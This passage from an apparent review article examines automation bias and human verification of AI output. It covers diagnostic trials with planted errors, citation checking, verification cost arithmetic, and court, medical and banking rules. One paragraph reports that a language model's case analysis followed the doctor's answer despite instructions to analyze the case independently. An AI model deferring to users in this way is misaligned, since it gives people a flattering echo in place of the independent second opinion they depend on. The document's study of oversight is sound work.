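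Specific warnings look more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested them on 72 doctors trained in AI in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Every doctor could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light, based on ratings from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't show which of the two cues helped, and a green light on a wrong answer could make doctors more likely to accept it.

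Some of the laboratory evidence probably overstates the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that found none tested experts on tasks from their own field. But experts can show the bias too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumor cells, then saw an AI estimate. They changed their answer in 67 of 560 assessments, and in 38 of them, about 7% of the total, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one. That rate did not rise under time pressure, although the resulting errors seemed larger.

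### Studies in which people and AI did better together

AI assistance can improve results even though people sometimes follow bad advice. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists read 658 lung cases twice, with and without an AI model, at least four weeks apart. With the model, accuracy was 91.7% rather than 83.2%, and the median reading time was 18.3% shorter. The model classifies tissue images and doesn't write text, so its errors aren't hallucinations, but the pathologists still had to decide when to trust it.

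In Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), 43 US doctors worked through difficult cases alone, then revised their answers after consulting a language model. Their average score rose from 75% to 82%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, scores went up in 52 cases and down in 12. Another 27 doctors, who could use the model from the start, averaged 85%, which was not significantly different from the first group's 82%.

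The transcripts also showed that the model's analysis appeared to follow the doctor's answers, even though it was instructed to analyze each case before considering them. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should keep the doctor's view out of the prompt until the model has replied.

Reviewers can also reject correct output. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, doctors with access to a language model averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without it, but the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. Written cases favor the model because nobody has to examine a patient or decide which facts matter, but the same failure occurs in clinics. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that Kenyan clinicians ignored many useful recommendations after unsuitable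 ones had reduced their confidence in the tool.

Review seems to work best on documents whose author remembers the events. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, so its errors are probably easier to spot than a fluent invention. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who edited that draft removed the statement, and the least experienced left it in.

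Busy reviewers also leave in some invented material. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, residents edited summaries written by doctors and by a model. The model's summaries needed over 20% fewer edits. After editing, they were more complete than the doctors' summaries but contained slightly more invented material.

### How two layers of checking combine

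Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are false. A checking tool catches 80% of the false ones, and a reviewer rejects everything it correctly flags. The number of false outputs left is

50 × (1 − 0.8) × (1 − r) = 10 × (1 − r)

where r is the share of the tool's misses that the reviewer catches. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors when working alone may catch far fewer of those the tool missed.

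| Checks | False outputs left |
|---|---|
| Reviewer alone, catching 70% | 15 |
| Tool alone, catching 80% | 10 |
| Both, with independent misses (r = 70%) | 3 |
| Both, if the reviewer catches a third of the tool's misses | about 7 |
| Both, if the reviewer misses everything the tool missed (r = 0) | 10 |

The one-third figure is roughly the rate at which doctors in the study by Biro and colleagues caught flawed drafts. A reviewer and a tool can miss the same error for two reasons. The reviewer may check less carefully because the tool flagged nothing, or the error may be hard for both people and software to detect. Training against complacency addresses only the first cause.

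A weak tool can leave more errors than no tool at all. If it catches only half of 50 errors, 25 remain. A reviewer who reads less carefully because she has the tool might catch a third of those, leaving about 17. She would have left 15 by reading everything carefully on her own.

Real tools also raise false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested five models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted citation errors. GPT-5, which could look things up in several steps, caught 84.4% of the errors and had an F1 score of 55%. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of errors caught) and precision (the share of flags that are right), so these figures imply a precision of about 41%. At that precision, a tool that caught 42 of 50 errors would also raise about 61 false alarms for a lawyer to check. All five models struggled with subtle errors,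 which a hurried lawyer is also likely to miss.

An organization can measure r by mixing known false outputs that the tool has passed into the reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many the reviewers catch. It then removes the rest before anyone acts on them.

### Deciding how much to check

A check is worth making if its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

p × d × H > C

where p is the chance that the statement is false, d is the chance that the check would reveal this, H is the harm if nobody corrects it in time, and C is the cost of the check.

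Suppose reading a cited decision takes $50 worth of a lawyer's time, each citation has a 1% chance of being bad, and reading the decisions would reveal 90% of the bad citations. The check pays for itself if a bad citation costs more than $50 ÷ (0.01 × 0.9), or about $5,600. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that a New York judge put the usual sanction at $1,500 to $5,000. A lawyer who counted only that penalty would skip the check. But the client could lose the case, and the opponent and the judge would spend time on the false citation. In Illinois, a firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that discovered the fake citations. Professional duties are useful because they make the lawyer responsible for harm that would otherwise fall on other people.

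H depends heavily on whether someone can undo the mistake. A wrong date in an internal memo does little harm if a colleague corrects it the next day. A firm can reverse a mistaken trade only at the new market price, and no one can take back a drug dose once the patient has received it. The most thorough check therefore belongs just before the step that can't be undone. In a discharge letter, this means checking the doses, allergies and follow-up dates against the record and reading the rest more quickly.

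If H is low, an organization can check a sample. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and formally evaluated 356 of them, or 4.7%. They looked for four kinds of error and rated the possible harm of each from 0 to 5. A random sample of this size gives a good estimate of how often the scribe makes mistakes, but checking it doesn't correct the other notes.

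### What courts and bar associations require

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, is advisory, although many states base their own conduct rules on the association's model rules. LawNext (2024) quotes its central requirement, that lawyers should not rely on AI output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review". The right degree depends on the tool and the task. The opinion suggests that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has had good experience with it. That suggestion calls for caution because Magesh and colleagues found frequent hallucinations in such tools in 2024. A lawyer who has never checked a tool's answers closely can also believe it has worked well simply because they missed its errors.

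The English High Court was firmer in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which requires lawyers to check any research done with AI against authoritative sources before relying on it, even if someone else did the research. According to New Law Journal (2025), the judges also told heads of chambers and law firm partners to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone understands these duties. In future cases, courts will ask whether they did so. Possible sanctions include costs orders, striking out the case and referral to a regulator.

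The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, has since considered whether lawyers should disclose their use of AI. Under its proposals, reported in Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*, lawyers would not have to disclose it if a named lawyer takes responsibility for the document. For trial witness statements, they would have to declare that they had not used AI. Checking citations would not help verify these statements, because their source is the witness's memory. According to Reed Smith, the Council reported a strong consensus in June 2026 that existing professional duties are sufficient for pleadings and legal arguments.

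The Supreme Court of Florida (2026) added a verification requirement to its procedural rules in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*. Since June 15, 2026, anyone who signs a court filing in Florida represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule applies equally to lawyers and people representing themselves, and sanctions range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. It replaced differing local orders, and Florida courts may no longer require filers to disclose whether they used AI.

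Signers represent that there are good grounds for the document, but only to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief". The new clause on authorities has no such qualification, so a signer who sincerely trusted a faulty tool has still made a false representation, although the judge can consider this when choosing a sanction. The clause is less clear about whether a cited case must support the point it is cited for, so a lawyer who cites a real case for something the court never decided might argue that the citation itself was accurate.

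### What medicine requires

The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, the family that includes current chatbots, warns that automation bias may lead clinicians to overlook errors they would otherwise have found. The guidance, which is not binding, recommends independent audits after a system's release.

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on human review. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that makes recommendations to clinicians is exempt from device regulation if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. A symbolic system that prints the rules it used can meet that condition much more easily than a language model, whose explanations are less reliable. The trials with planted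 errors suggest that some clinicians will rely on the software's advice whatever the developer intended.

NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes treats products that summarize consultations as likely medical devices. It expects health organizations to assess clinical safety before introducing a product, and clinicians to review each draft before using it. Requiring review achieves little if clinicians don't have time to do it. *From model failure to system harm* cites recent work arguing that real oversight requires knowledge, attention, authority to decide and an effective opportunity to intervene.

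### What financial supervisors require

On April 17, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance that US banks had used to manage the risks of their models. The new guidance, which the OCC published as *Model Risk Management* (2026), sets out principles for developing, validating and monitoring models, but excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It is not enforceable, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

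The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software that doesn't rest on a statistical, economic or financial theory. It might therefore cover neither a language model that drafts a bank's loan summaries nor a rule engine that checks them against the bank's lending policy. Other banking and consumer laws still apply, but American Banker notes that bankers must resolve many AI questions themselves. In April the agencies said they planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

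The rules for brokers are more concrete. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, said in a 2024 notice that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Firms must therefore supervise AI-written messages to customers. A qualified supervisor must approve most material aimed at retail investors before it is used, and the firm must keep a copy with the supervisor's name and the date.

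In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk have applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate the capital they must hold. The principles' definition of a model includes systems with qualitative outputs, so it can cover a language model that writes text. Each bank must make a senior manager responsible for its model-risk framework.

### Responsibility and proof

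| | Law | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for an error | The signer, and in England possibly the firm's leaders | The clinician and the employer, and sometimes the manufacturer | The firm and the approving supervisor, and in Britain a named senior manager |
| Proof of checking | The signature, with no separate record of what the signer checked | The approved note and a safety assessment of the product | For retail material, a copy with the approver's name and date |
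| Check with the clearest basis in the rules | Citation check | Testing, if the product is a medical device | Testing of conventional models |
| Checks without a specific requirement | Recomputation and held-out testing | Citation checks and recomputation | Citation checks, recomputation and, under the US guidance, testing of generative AI |

A general duty of care or competence can still require any of these checks in a particular case. But none of the texts described here explicitly requires a professional to recompute a figure that a language model produced, although a wrong dose or profit margin can do as much harm as a false citation. Auditing standards recognize recalculation as a form of evidence, but they apply to audits, not everyday analysis.

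A signature proves that someone accepted responsibility, but it is poor evidence that the person opened the sources. After the false citations in the Delaware fee dispute, the judge had to order the lawyer to say whether he had personally reviewed the opinions. A short log would provide a record of that review, and could list the source, page, checker, date and any correction for each important statement. It takes little extra time if the checker fills it in while reading.

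### Whether checking cancels the time saved

One objection to human review is that verifying every statement in a document may take as long as writing it. Studies of patient messages give this some support. In research at New York University, AI drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply, or 7%, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. One extra look at the patient's record could easily use up that time.

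*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health workers in New York used only 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients. The system also drafted replies to messages that needed none, which gave staff more to read. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, which found that drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work. For AI-written consultation notes, *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, or an hour and a half a day for a clinician who sees 20 patients.

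Other results are more favorable to AI assistance. Guo and colleagues' pathologists were faster and more accurate with AI. The doctors in Pakistan who could use a language model scored far higher than those who couldn't, in about the same time per case. The German expert witness who tested HAIMEDA saved time overall on a few reports, though his final review took longer. In Cusacovich and colleagues' simulation, consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant, but the doctors included the right diagnosis among their answers more often (74.6% against 62.3%).

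How much time a model saves depends largely on how long its output takes to check compared with doing the work by hand. A lawyer can spend hours finding a decision that supports an argument, but may need only ten minutes to read one that the model has found. The lawyer still saves time even if a few of the suggested cases are useless. A model saves a doctor less time when it summarizes a long hospital record, because the doctor can find omissions only by reading the record, which is most of the work of writing the summary.

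Published time savings also depend on how carefully people checked. If doctors save 20 seconds per message but miss two thirds of the flawed drafts, part of the saving comes from skipped checks that someone else may have to make later. A federal judge in Texas wrote that her own busy court has "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations".
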